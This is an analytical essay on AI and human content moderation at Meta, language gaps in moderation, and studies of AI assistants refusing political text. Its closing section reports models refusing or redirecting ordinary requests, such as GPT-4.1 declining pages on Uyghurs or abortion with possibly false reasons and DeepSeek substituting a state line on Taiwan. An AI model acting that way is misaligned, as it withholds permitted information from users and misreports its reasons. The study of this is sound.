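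Meta also chose which company's model interprets its rules. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), which summarises a June Financial Times report, says that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The study of Bluesky's policy found that two models can interpret a rule on rudeness differently, so switching models could change what Meta removes even if its rules stay the same.

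The models learned partly from earlier decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. A model trained on decisions from before January 2025 would learn rules that Meta has since abandoned, and might keep removing posts that the company now allows. Meta would consider those removals mistakes, though GLAAD would welcome them.

Meta's regular statistics don't show how often its removals are wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, or over two million a day. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day, so the share of those removals that are wrong could be very small or very large. A bug also briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

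The same report shows that such statistics can change when reviewers label posts differently. The share of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta plans to use AI to help with this measurement too. If the AI used for measurement has the same blind spots as the AI that removes posts, it will count the posts that the removal AI missed as harmless. Developers who graded a chatbot with Perspective had a similar problem, because they couldn't see Perspective's errors.

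### Ninety per cent of what?

In June the Financial Times reported that Meta planned to go much further by the end of the year. Other outlets repeated the story with different versions of its most striking number:

| Outlet | What AI would replace | For all content? |
|---|---|---|
| heise online | Nine out of ten moderation tasks | No, certain types |
| 凤凰网科技 | More than 90% of human review | No, certain types |
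| EMARKETER | More than 90% of content review employees | No, certain types |
| The News International | More than 90% of the review workload | No, specific formats |
| Social Media Today | 90% of staff in the headline, 90% of tasks in the text | Apparently yes |

The table's last three rows come from EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) and Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

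The figure of more than 90% most plausibly refers to a planned cut in human review for some kinds of content, not to a number of jobs. 凤凰网科技 attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter, who also said that LLMs had taken over about half of the requests for human review in 2026. Hutchinson attributes the 50% figure to Meta itself. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that figure to 2025, probably by mistake.

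Both percentages refer to work that people would otherwise have done. Older classifiers already made most of Meta's decisions, so the plan affects the cases that the company had previously thought worth human review. It matters a great deal which types of content the 90% covers. Few people would object to automating nine tenths of the decisions on counterfeit handbags, but more people would object if the decisions were about insults to religion.

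The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta dismissed about 8,000 people across the whole company in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 to different work. In moderation, heise online expects outside contractors to lose their jobs first. Meta says its motive is quality, not saving money.

### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

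The claim about quality rests on tests in which the new systems, on average, made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Meta gave these figures to the Financial Times in June and to the Guardian in November, when it called them the results of its latest tests. Meta was changing models around the time it first gave the figures, so it is unclear which model they describe.

The word "mistakes" is ambiguous as well. Suppose human reviewers judge 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They find 700 of these, miss 300, and wrongly remove 100 acceptable posts. A system that finds 10% more violations finds 770 and misses 230. How many acceptable posts it removes depends on what the 13% refers to:

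| Meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" | Wrongful removals by people | Wrongful removals by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful removals | 100 | 87 |
| A lower share of removals that are wrongful | 100 | 94 |
| Fewer wrongful removals and missed violations combined | 100 | 118 |

In the last case, the system makes fewer mistakes overall but silences more people. Meta's full statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which fits the first two meanings better.

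Even on the most favourable reading, the total number of wrongful removals could rise, because software can review far more posts than people can. If the system reviews 30,000 posts like these, it would wrongly remove 261.

As with Perspective's scores, the share of removals that are wrong also depends on how common violations are. In the example, about one in ten of the system's removals is wrong. Suppose Meta applies the system to 10,000 ordinary posts, of which only 100 break the rules. With the same error rates, it would find 77 violations and wrongly remove about 96 acceptable posts, so more than half of its removals would be wrong.

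An overall drop in mistakes can also hide a rise for a small group. If 20 of the reviewers' 100 wrongful removals and 30 of the system's 87 affected speakers of African American English, mistakes would fall 13% overall but rise 50% for those speakers. The same can happen with languages. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but coverage doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

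The significance of the 13% improvement also depends on which reviewers the systems were compared with. It is a modest achievement if they outperformed hurried contractors, with Meta's most experienced reviewers supplying the correct answers, but an impressive one if they make fewer mistakes than those experienced reviewers.

The figures also don't measure whether the rule is right. A system that followed the current text perfectly would leave up "Gay people are mentally ill," and GLAAD would object to the system for that reason.

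### What employees describe

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who called the move to AI a mess. According to Dupré, some tried to raise a problem with another team and found that the team no longer existed. They described "skeleton teams" that kept two thirds or half of their former staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarises the same article, says some teams lost half or two thirds of their staff, which would be a deeper cut.

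The employees said that wrongly punished users now find it harder to get help, even if they know someone at the company. Meta replied that people can appeal. Both can be true, and a worse appeals process could cancel out more accurate first decisions. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts and appeals restore 40, leaving 60 wrongly removed. If the new system wrongly removes 87 and appeals restore only 20, 67 remain wrongly removed.

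Anonymous employees are not a random sample. People who handle escalated cases see the failures but not the millions of routine decisions that went well, and many of them have reason to fear for their jobs. But the Financial Times heard similar complaints in June, when one insider told it that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts. Meta could settle much of this by publishing its new systems' error rates for each language and policy.

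In earlier recommendations, which Futurism quotes, GLAAD argued that Meta should use AI to flag posts for human review, not to remove them automatically. This would prevent some wrongful removals, but abusive posts would stay up until someone had time to look at them.

The Guardian also reported that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The monthly average was more than six times as high in 2026, but the count includes only cases that reached this group. It would rise if more people had heard of the group, the group had searched harder, or a few campaigns had encouraged their supporters to report. It doesn't show how many accounts Meta wrongly closed, or how many of the 657 broke a rule. Some of the 2026 cases also came before Meta announced the new systems in mid-March.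 The increase is still a good reason to ask Meta for its own figures.

### Accusations of political bias

Conservatives have long said that platforms treat them unfairly, and The Express Tribune's *Meta policy fuels hate speech, survey finds* describes their complaint that fact-checking was a way to curtail free speech and censor right-wing content. In January 2025 Meta moved content moderation teams from California to Texas to counter the impression of liberal bias. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* objects that Meta had always had moderation teams in Texas, and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, set the policies.

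That objection is sound for the rules, but a moderator's politics could still influence how she applies a vague one. Conservatives also had a case against the rules themselves. The old ban on saying that a group doesn't exist could apply to a religious user who denied that anyone can change sex, while the opposite view was always allowed. A company can enforce such a rule consistently and still favour one side of a political dispute.

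The current rules are open to the same charge from the opposite side, since they allow one kind of insult against gay and transgender people that they forbid against religious believers. Critics of the new AI systems also suspect political effects. According to bdnews24.com, monitoring groups saw account restrictions surge during major political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the US, and some employees suggested opaque AI could hide contentious decisions. Meta called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless" and said everyone is subject to the same rules.

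Sending a platform's system pairs of posts that differ only in the political group they attack, as Fasching and Lelkes did with commercial services, would be a more informative test of political bias than counting each side's removals. The counts wouldn't settle the matter because conservatives' removed posts in Haimson and colleagues' survey had often broken the rules.

Neutral enforcement of a neutral rule may still affect the two sides differently. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, show how with a mathematical model in which moderators remove toxic posts and pay no attention to ideology. Users belong to a majority group A or a minority group B, and each writes either toxic or civil posts. A reader gets this much satisfaction from a post:

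*U* = *αH* + (1 − *α*)*V* + *ε*

*H* is 0 if the writer shares the reader's ideology and −1 if not. *V* is 0 for a civil post and −1 for a toxic one. *ε* is a random element between −1 and 1, and *α* is the weight readers give to ideology as opposed to toxicity. If *α* is 0.7, readers prefer a toxic post from their own side, which scores −0.3 before *ε* is added, to a civil post from the other side, which scores −0.7.

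People in the model write partly for the reactions they expect. When moderators remove toxic posts, the remaining posts reach more readers, and that helps only writers whose readers mostly agree with them. Suppose 70% of a forum's users belong to A, and that every reader likes posts from their own side and replies angrily to the rest. A civil post reaches 100 people before moderation and 120 afterwards:

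| Writer | Before moderation | After moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 likes, 30 angry replies | 84 likes, 36 angry replies |
| Group B | 30 likes, 70 angry replies | 36 likes, 84 angry replies |

Writers from A now have more reason to post and writers from B have less, although nobody has removed civil posts from either group. If some of B's writers give up, B's readers will find fewer posts they agree with. They may conclude that the platform is biased against them, when the reason is that some writers on their own side have stopped posting.

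The result holds only when the groups are strongly hostile to each other and one is a clear majority. Everyone in the model also benefits from seeing less toxic content. Bao and Liu considered showing people more posts from their own side, which protects minority writers from hostility but narrows their audience and can revive toxicity within each group. Having many politically neutral users helps as well, but if there are only a few, they may fall silent themselves.

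The minority can be of any politics, whether conservatives on a mostly liberal platform or the reverse, so the model is useful for thinking about complaints from both sides. It isn't evidence that the effect occurs on Facebook. Moderators in the model also identify toxicity correctly, whereas real classifiers have made more mistakes about some groups than others. Toxic posts in the basic version have no particular target, so it doesn't cover someone who stops writing because strangers call her mentally ill. Removing abuse could make it easier for her to post.

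### What happened after the rules changed

The main attempt to measure the effect of Meta's new rules is a survey by three campaign groups, GLAAD, UltraViolet and All Out. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports over 5,000 respondents, while the groups later said there were about 7,000. Respondents came from 86 countries and answered in six languages. According to The Advocate, 72% saw more hate against protected groups, 77% felt less safe, and more than a quarter had been direct targets of hate or harassment. One in six reported gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms.

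These answers show that many people in the targeted groups feel worse off, but not how much abuse increased. The organisers recruited respondents by email and social media, and people who follow a campaign against Meta's policy are more likely than others to answer and to have noticed the policy's effects. 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy* reports that the respondents' average age was 50. The survey asked whether people had been targets since January 2025. Without the same question for an earlier period, one in four could be an increase, a decrease or no change.

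Meta, however, reports from its own data that violations stayed about as common as before in most categories. In an open letter to Meta, UltraViolet (2025) objects that such figures probably understate the harm because the company has narrowed its definition of harmful content.

UltraViolet's objection is correct in principle. Suppose that in 2024, 10 of every 10,000 posts people saw were hateful under the old rule. That number then rises to 14, but the new rule allows four of them, so Meta reports 10 violations both times. An unchanged rate therefore wouldn't rule out an increase in hate, though the objection doesn't show that one occurred. Meta could check by having the same people apply both rules to samples of posts from before and after the change.

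The evidence from Twitter, now X, is somewhat stronger. Bao and Liu cite a 2023 study by Hickey and colleagues in which hate speech nearly doubled after the company relaxed its rules in 2022, the year Elon Musk bought it. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from the digital-rights network APC, cites figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common and those for transgender people 62% more common. X sued the group, and a court dismissed the case in 2024.

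Counts of derogatory words include reclaimed slurs and posts that quote abuse to condemn it. A surge of arguments about hate speech could also raise these counts. But only a great deal of such quotation could explain increases this large, and both the campaign group and the academic researchers found a rise.

The cause is harder to establish. While relaxing the rules, Musk also dismissed much of the safety staff, let suspended users return and sold verification badges. Some users may also have posted abuse to test or celebrate the new ownership. The looser rules probably contributed, but the available figures can't separate their effect from that of the returning users or the staff cuts.

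Stricter moderation can also change who posts. Bao and Liu cite research on Reddit, which banned several toxic communities in 2020. Some toxic members of those communities became more active afterwards, but most members posted less or left, especially the less toxic ones. Measuring only the remaining abuse would miss this drop in participation.

Meta changed its rules, narrowed its search for violations and ended fact-checking in the United States, all in the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The fact-checking change is the easiest to study, because it applied only in the United States and researchers can compare American users with those elsewhere. The new rules applied everywhere at once, which left no comparison group. The move to LLMs would be easier to study than the new rules, because Meta is introducing the systems in phases. If it published the switch date for each language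 and type of content, outsiders could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't.

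## Arabic, Hebrew and languages with little training data

In May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. That month, protests against the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, grew into a war between Israel and Hamas, and many users accused Facebook and Instagram of silencing Palestinians. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review disputed moderation decisions, called for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy and business network, which published its findings in September 2022.

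### Wrongful removals in Arabic, missed abuse in Hebrew

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the conflict, read individual cases and analysed internal data. It found that Meta had both over-moderated and under-moderated content in Arabic and in Hebrew. Over-moderation was greater in Arabic, even after allowing for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers. Under-moderation was greater in Hebrew, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Meta also left up some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis or praised Hamas.

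The lack of a Hebrew classifier can produce both imbalances. Suppose people write 10,000 posts in each language, and 200 in each break the rules. In Arabic, a classifier finds 160 of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable posts, or 196. In Hebrew, Meta relies on users' reports and removes 40 violations and 20 acceptable posts. Meta then wrongly removes nearly ten times as many posts in Arabic as in Hebrew, and leaves up four times as many violations in Hebrew as in Arabic.

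BSR judged the Arabic classifier likely to be less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because fewer people write in it. The classifier had also learned from human reviewers' decisions, and Meta may not have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. If a reviewer from another country misread a Palestinian expression as a threat, the classifier could learn to repeat the mistake. Hebrew reviewers were much more likely to understand what they read, since the language is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel.

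Other errors had nothing to do with classifiers. A contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added "#AlAqsa" to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results. The number of cases also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic or Hebrew reviewers.

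BSR published no error rates because it considered Meta's data too weak to disclose in detail. It also didn't know how often posts in each language broke the rules. Arabic speakers could have more posts wrongly removed per person, even with an equally accurate classifier, if more of their posts mentioned armed groups and were therefore harder to judge. These gaps in the data don't affect the finding that Meta had not built a Hebrew classifier.

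### Bias without intent

BSR found several instances of unintentional bias at Meta, in which a policy that looks neutral affects some people differently. It found no evidence of intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats some people differently.

Some of the unintentional bias came from the rules themselves. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations banned praise of groups on its list, which draws heavily on US terrorist designations. Hamas is on the list and also governed Gaza. The policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, so a Gazan who praised a local official for repairing a road could break a rule that an Israeli would rarely encounter. Violations of this policy carry especially heavy penalties, so mistakes in applying it also did Palestinians more harm.

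Meta has a serious defence, because American law forbids "material support" for designated terrorist organisations. But Human Rights Watch argues that, as far as is publicly known, US law doesn't prohibit such groups from using free social media. Even on a cautious reading of the law, banning an account run by Hamas is easier to justify than deleting praise of Hamas by someone unconnected to the group. BSR recommended that Meta publicly explain how it understood its legal obligations.

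Rights groups welcomed the review but rejected the idea that the bias was unintended. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), they said they had complained for years because of Meta's "constant and deliberate actions to censor the voices" of Palestinians. Access Now, a digital-rights group, asked whether the company would repair the harm immediately.

BSR's finding that the bias was unintentional is easier to defend for 2021 than for later years, since a company can neglect a language without wanting to hurt its speakers. Once Meta had the report, leaving a known problem unfixed meant giving something else priority, even if nobody at the company wished Palestinians ill.

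### After 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its assault on Gaza, hateful comments surged, and Meta lowered the score at which its systems hid them. The Intercept (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the threshold for hostile speech fell to 25% in the Palestinian market, compared with a standard 80%. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta had first lowered it to 40% across the region. That worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

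If the scores are probabilities, Meta at first treated a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation, then treated a missed violation as three times as bad as a wrongly hidden comment. That change is defensible during a war, when comments may encourage killing, but a separate threshold for one population is harder to defend.

Meta's explanation could justify the difference, because the same score implies a higher probability of a violation in places where violations are more common. Suppose the odds that a comment broke the rules were twice as high in the Palestinian territories as in the rest of the region. A comment with a score of 25% would then have a 40% chance of breaking them, which matches the threshold used elsewhere. But this calculation assumes that the classifier works equally well on Palestinian Arabic, and BSR had warned a year earlier that it probably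 didn't. If harmless Palestinian expressions got high scores by mistake, lowering the threshold would hide many more of them.

Israelis also had acceptable posts removed. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the thresholds of its graphic and violent content classifier for posts in all languages from Israel and Gaza. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports that Meta still hadn't restored the earlier thresholds when the Board ruled on two removals caused by the change.

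### What 1,050 cases can show

To document what Meta was removing, Human Rights Watch asked social media users in October 2023, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to send evidence of censorship of any view about Israel or Palestine. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email. Its researchers checked screenshots, notices from Meta and the context of each post, and excluded cases that they couldn't verify or that might incite violence or hatred. Of the resulting 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

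Some of the mistakes are hard to explain as differences of opinion. Meta used its rule on nudity and sexual activity to remove a picture, posted by several users, of a dead Palestinian father holding his dead daughter, both fully clothed. It also removed "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam. One user said her comments disappeared after a few hours at first, and almost immediately by the next day, which suggests software was removing them. In over 300 cases, users couldn't appeal.

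The ratio of 1,049 to one doesn't measure how Meta treats the two sides. People who follow Human Rights Watch, or who heard about its request from friends, may be much more likely to support Palestine, and the group cautions that its cases don't reflect the overall distribution of censorship. It kept only the cases it judged wrongful, so the collection can't show what share of removals were mistakes. Most of the posts were in English, so they are poor evidence about Arabic classifiers. Human Rights Watch blamed the removals on Meta's dangerous organisations policy, inconsistent enforcement and government requests, as well as automation. The collection does show that wrongful removals were numerous and occurred in more than 60 countries.

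Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict in 2021, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. About 60% of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% would have left them up. The difference comes from annotators who thought Facebook had applied its rule correctly but disliked the rule.

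This sample is also skewed. The researchers recruited people through one author's Facebook account, 93% of those who submitted posts considered Facebook "highly biased", and only 4% of the posts came from people in Palestine. Users are more likely to submit a removal that angered them than one they accept. The annotators understood Arabic better than many of Meta's reviewers, but Jewish Israelis reading translations of the same posts might have called more of them threatening, and neither group is neutral.

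### What Meta has changed

BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta (2025) reports in its final update that it has fully implemented 16 of them. Meta counts a recommendation as complete even when it has carried out only the part it had agreed to. It says four were already in place when it first responded in 2022.

Some of the changes are substantial. Meta (2024) replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections, peace agreements and human rights. It divided the listed groups into two tiers, with lighter restrictions on speech about armed groups that fight soldiers but don't intentionally target civilians. After the October attack it increased its capacity to review Hebrew. In November 2024 it introduced a system that recognises Arabic dialects and sends posts to the reviewers most likely to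 understand them, which addresses one of the causes of error BSR identified.

The Hebrew classifier shows why completing a recommendation may change little. Meta (2023) listed the recommendation as complete in September 2023. The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, says that soon after 7 October Meta admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it didn't have enough data. The Intercept (2023) reported that in November Facebook approved test advertisements that 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, had submitted to check its screening. This is weaker evidence against the classifier, since nobody outside Meta knew whether it was used on advertisements.

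Meta also knew less about its mistakes in Hebrew. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* describes documents indicating that the company didn't have the same processes for measuring accuracy in Hebrew as in Arabic. If a classifier misses most abuse and nobody measures its accuracy, the company may conclude that there is little abuse.

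Tracking hate speech against each group separately would have helped people on both sides, but Meta has dropped BSR's recommendation to do so. BSR had found that Meta counted hate speech without recording whom it attacked, so the company couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. Jewish organisations had reported antisemitic posts that Meta failed to remove. Meta considered the recommendation for three years and decided in 2025 not to proceed, citing limited resources and other priorities. Its overall figure for hate speech could therefore stay flat while attacks on Jews or Muslims doubled and attacks on other groups fell.

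Critics say the imbalance has outlasted the reforms. In a joint letter that October, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), 12 organisations accused Meta of still removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. A later report by 7amleh makes the same complaint. A fair test would have fluent speakers of Arabic and Hebrew judge random samples of removed and remaining posts, but only Meta has the data to run one.

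### Why errors follow investment

A company that wants a classifier for a new language needs text that resembles what people post, annotators who understand it, and a test set with reliable answers. English has all three in abundance. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, reports in *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) that English accounts for about 64% of websites, though only 16% of the world's people speak it.

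Researchers call a language "low-resource" when it lacks good and varied training data, even if it has many speakers. Tamil has about 80 million speakers, and Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, has about 100 million. Elswah and colleagues argue that a language's resources depend partly on how valuable technology companies think its speakers are. The companies reply that tools for these languages are difficult and expensive to build. Both explanations can be true, since a company will pay for a difficult classifier if it expects enough revenue from the people who need it.

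The gap between languages can be large even within one product. In a 2021 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A newspaper that rejected comments scoring above 0.8 would have blocked the English insult and published the Hindi one, even though no editor had decided that Hindi speakers should put up with more abuse.

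Scarce data can't explain every difference between languages. Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, although German has plenty of training data. Outsiders can't find out why, because Jigsaw never described its annotators. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to publish its accuracy separately for each language, since a single average hides the worst results.

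### Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying moderation in four low-resource languages. They interviewed users, reviewers and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The table combines some of their results.

| Language | Speakers | Respondents who had content removed or restricted | A problem in human review |
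|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | About 80 million | 57.8% | Some reviewers saw machine translations into English and weren't told the original language |
| Quechua | About 10 million | 42.2% | Reviewers applied a policy translated from English into Spanish and then Quechua |
| Maghrebi Arabic | About 100 million | 41.4% | Reviewers judged posts from across the Arab world |
| Kiswahili | About 80 million | 22.4% | Mostly Kenyan reviewers also judged Tanzanian posts |

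The percentages rely on users' memories and include posts that broke the rules, so they aren't error rates. They also don't isolate the effect of language. Some of the Quechua respondents posted only in Spanish, and some Quechua speakers switched from Spanish to Quechua because platforms often didn't moderate it at all. The lack of a working classifier gave them some freedom, but it also left Quechua speakers with less protection. Former reviewers described leaving up harmful posts because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so matched nothing in the policy.

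The interviews show how such errors get into software. Reviewers had to judge 700 to 1,000 items a day, sometimes in an unfamiliar dialect. An eight-hour shift with an hour's break allows 25 to 36 seconds for each. The same outsourced workers increasingly label data for automated systems. *New CDT research report*, Thakur's summary of Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), adds that inadequate training data and a lack of diversity among developers significantly reduce accuracy in the Maghrebi dialects.

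Some gaps come from the rules, so better data wouldn't close them. Tamil users said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. OpenAI's moderation service does list it, so a company can change this by adding a word to its list.

TikTok adapts more of its rules to local norms. Its reviewers would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but leave up the same video from Tunisia. It allowed Kenyans, but not Tanzanians, to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant. This approach respects local norms but works against people who want to change them, such as a Gulf woman who objects to the dress code. Reviewers also told the researchers that they forgot which rule applied where. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has people review posts from their own country and uses little automation.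 Its users seem satisfied, though it has only three million.

Researchers in these regions have built some of the missing datasets, often with students and friends as annotators. Many told Elswah and colleagues that technology companies don't consult them. Hiring these researchers would probably be one of the cheapest improvements, at least compared with building a classifier from scratch.

Researchers have more recently found similar gaps after a post is reported or removed. In the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026), Gamage and colleagues document deepfakes in South Asian languages that stayed online after people reported them, while platforms removed equivalent ones in English. Thakur describes gender-based abuse of Quechua women who post on social media.

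In the same issue, Chala analyses 147 Oversight Board decisions and finds that English-language cases had procedural advantages. According to the article's title, language shaped "procedure, not outcome", so the Board doesn't seem to have ruled differently by language once it took a case. But the Board hears very few cases, and most users depend on Meta's ordinary appeals. In Magdy and colleagues' sample, people had appealed against about 300 of the deletions and succeeded in 16.

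### Languages spoken by 98% of people online

Meta says its new AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online and can adapt to regional slang and code words. LLMs could plausibly narrow the gap between languages with little training data and those with more. They need fewer labelled examples in each language than older classifiers did, because they can apply what they have learned in one language to another. A model trained on some Tamil may do better than a reviewer who sees only a machine translation.

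But the figure counts people, and many people speak more than one language. A woman who speaks Quechua and Spanish is among the 98% if the systems handle Spanish, even if they can't process her Quechua posts. Someone who writes in Moroccan Arabic may count as covered because the systems handle Arabic, although BSR found that an Arabic classifier can perform poorly on a particular dialect.

Sabadin and colleagues tested freely available systems in multiple languages and found that they mostly did worse than native speakers. This is a reason for caution, though Meta's systems may well be better. Standard tests won't necessarily settle the question, because Mustafa and Wu, also in the 2026 special issue, found systematic gaps in how multilingual safety tests cover languages with little training data. A model can score well on a multilingual test that leaves out the languages it handles worst.

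Meta's plan to rely less on outside contractors also affects its main fix for Arabic moderation. The November 2024 dialect system sends posts to people who understand them, but sixteen months later Meta announced that AI would take over much of that work. If the people who know Palestinian or Moroccan Arabic leave, Meta will lose the reviewers best able to notice when the AI misreads a dialect. It could instead pay them to write test posts and check the AI's decisions, and publish the results for each dialect.

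## What AI assistants refuse to say about politics

Social networks moderate posts after people have written them, but an AI developer's policy applies earlier, when someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT to help draft a post or asks it about a political dispute. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had LLMs edit people's social media posts, and had to discard the cases in which a model refused. Refusals are also harder to study than deletions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made the request sees a refusal.

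### Filters and refusals

An assistant can withhold political text through a filter or a trained refusal. A filter is a separate moderation classifier that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever it flags. A trained refusal comes from the model itself, which has learned to decline certain requests. ChatGPT appears to use both. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT users see an answer only if the GPT model writes one and OpenAI's moderation endpoint doesn't flag it.

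A company that builds a product on someone else's model can often replace the filter or switch it off, but trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they come with every downloaded copy. The moderation endpoint returns a category and a score, whereas a model that refuses writes an explanation, which may be wrong.

Outsiders can't always tell whether the model itself or a separate filter has stopped an answer. GPT-5 sometimes returned an undocumented error message about limited access "for safety reasons", and the Chinese model DeepSeek returned one that read "Content Exists Risk". These messages look more like they came from a filter. Dai and colleagues counted them as refusals, so their figures for these two models probably include both the model's own refusals and the filter's blocks.

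### 3,121 Wikipedia pages

Dai and colleagues repeated the same test every week or two in the summer of 2025 to find out what the systems block and whether that changes. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and collected Wikipedia pages about them. They submitted each page to the moderation endpoint and asked three LLMs to repeat it word for word.

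| System | Pages flagged or refused | Pages on Chinese sensitive topics flagged or refused | Most frequent subject among blocked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Chinese sensitive topics |

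If ChatGPT had applied both GPT-5 and the endpoint to these pages, it would have blocked between 2.4% and 3.6% of them, depending on how much the two overlapped. The endpoint blocked about twice as many pages as GPT-5. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags, including one on a page about Joe Biden's family that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

GPT-4.1's refusal rate is hard to interpret because about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 1.2%, almost the same as GPT-5's. But length may not be the real reason, since GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China on the grounds of length, yet repeated more than 380 longer pages.

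GPT-5's refusal rate may be too low, because it leaves out answers that neither refused nor complied. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version without the graphic parts. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead described the island as an "inalienable part of China". If a developer trains its models to redirect users instead of refusing, the refusal rate falls even if users get no more of what they asked for.

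Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% without any announcement. The researchers had collected about ten pages per topic, so the increase represents roughly four more refusals. GPT-5 and the endpoint showed no such increase.

In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion, on the stated grounds that they contained dosages and dangerous procedural details. That week, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion pills. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards. To check whether this was chance, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in three earlier rounds. If the chance of refusal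 had always been 75%, that would happen only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4.1 probably did change. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why, and the timing of the Texas bill may be a coincidence.

Hardly anyone asks an assistant to recite an encyclopedia, so the test is better at detecting changes than at measuring how often users are refused.

### Protest flyers about presidents and kings

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used requests closer to those a political activist might make. It tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, using only English prompts sent from Australia. The researchers reached the models through cloud services and switched off those services' filters, so the results reflect the models' own refusals. People who use the companies' apps may get different answers.

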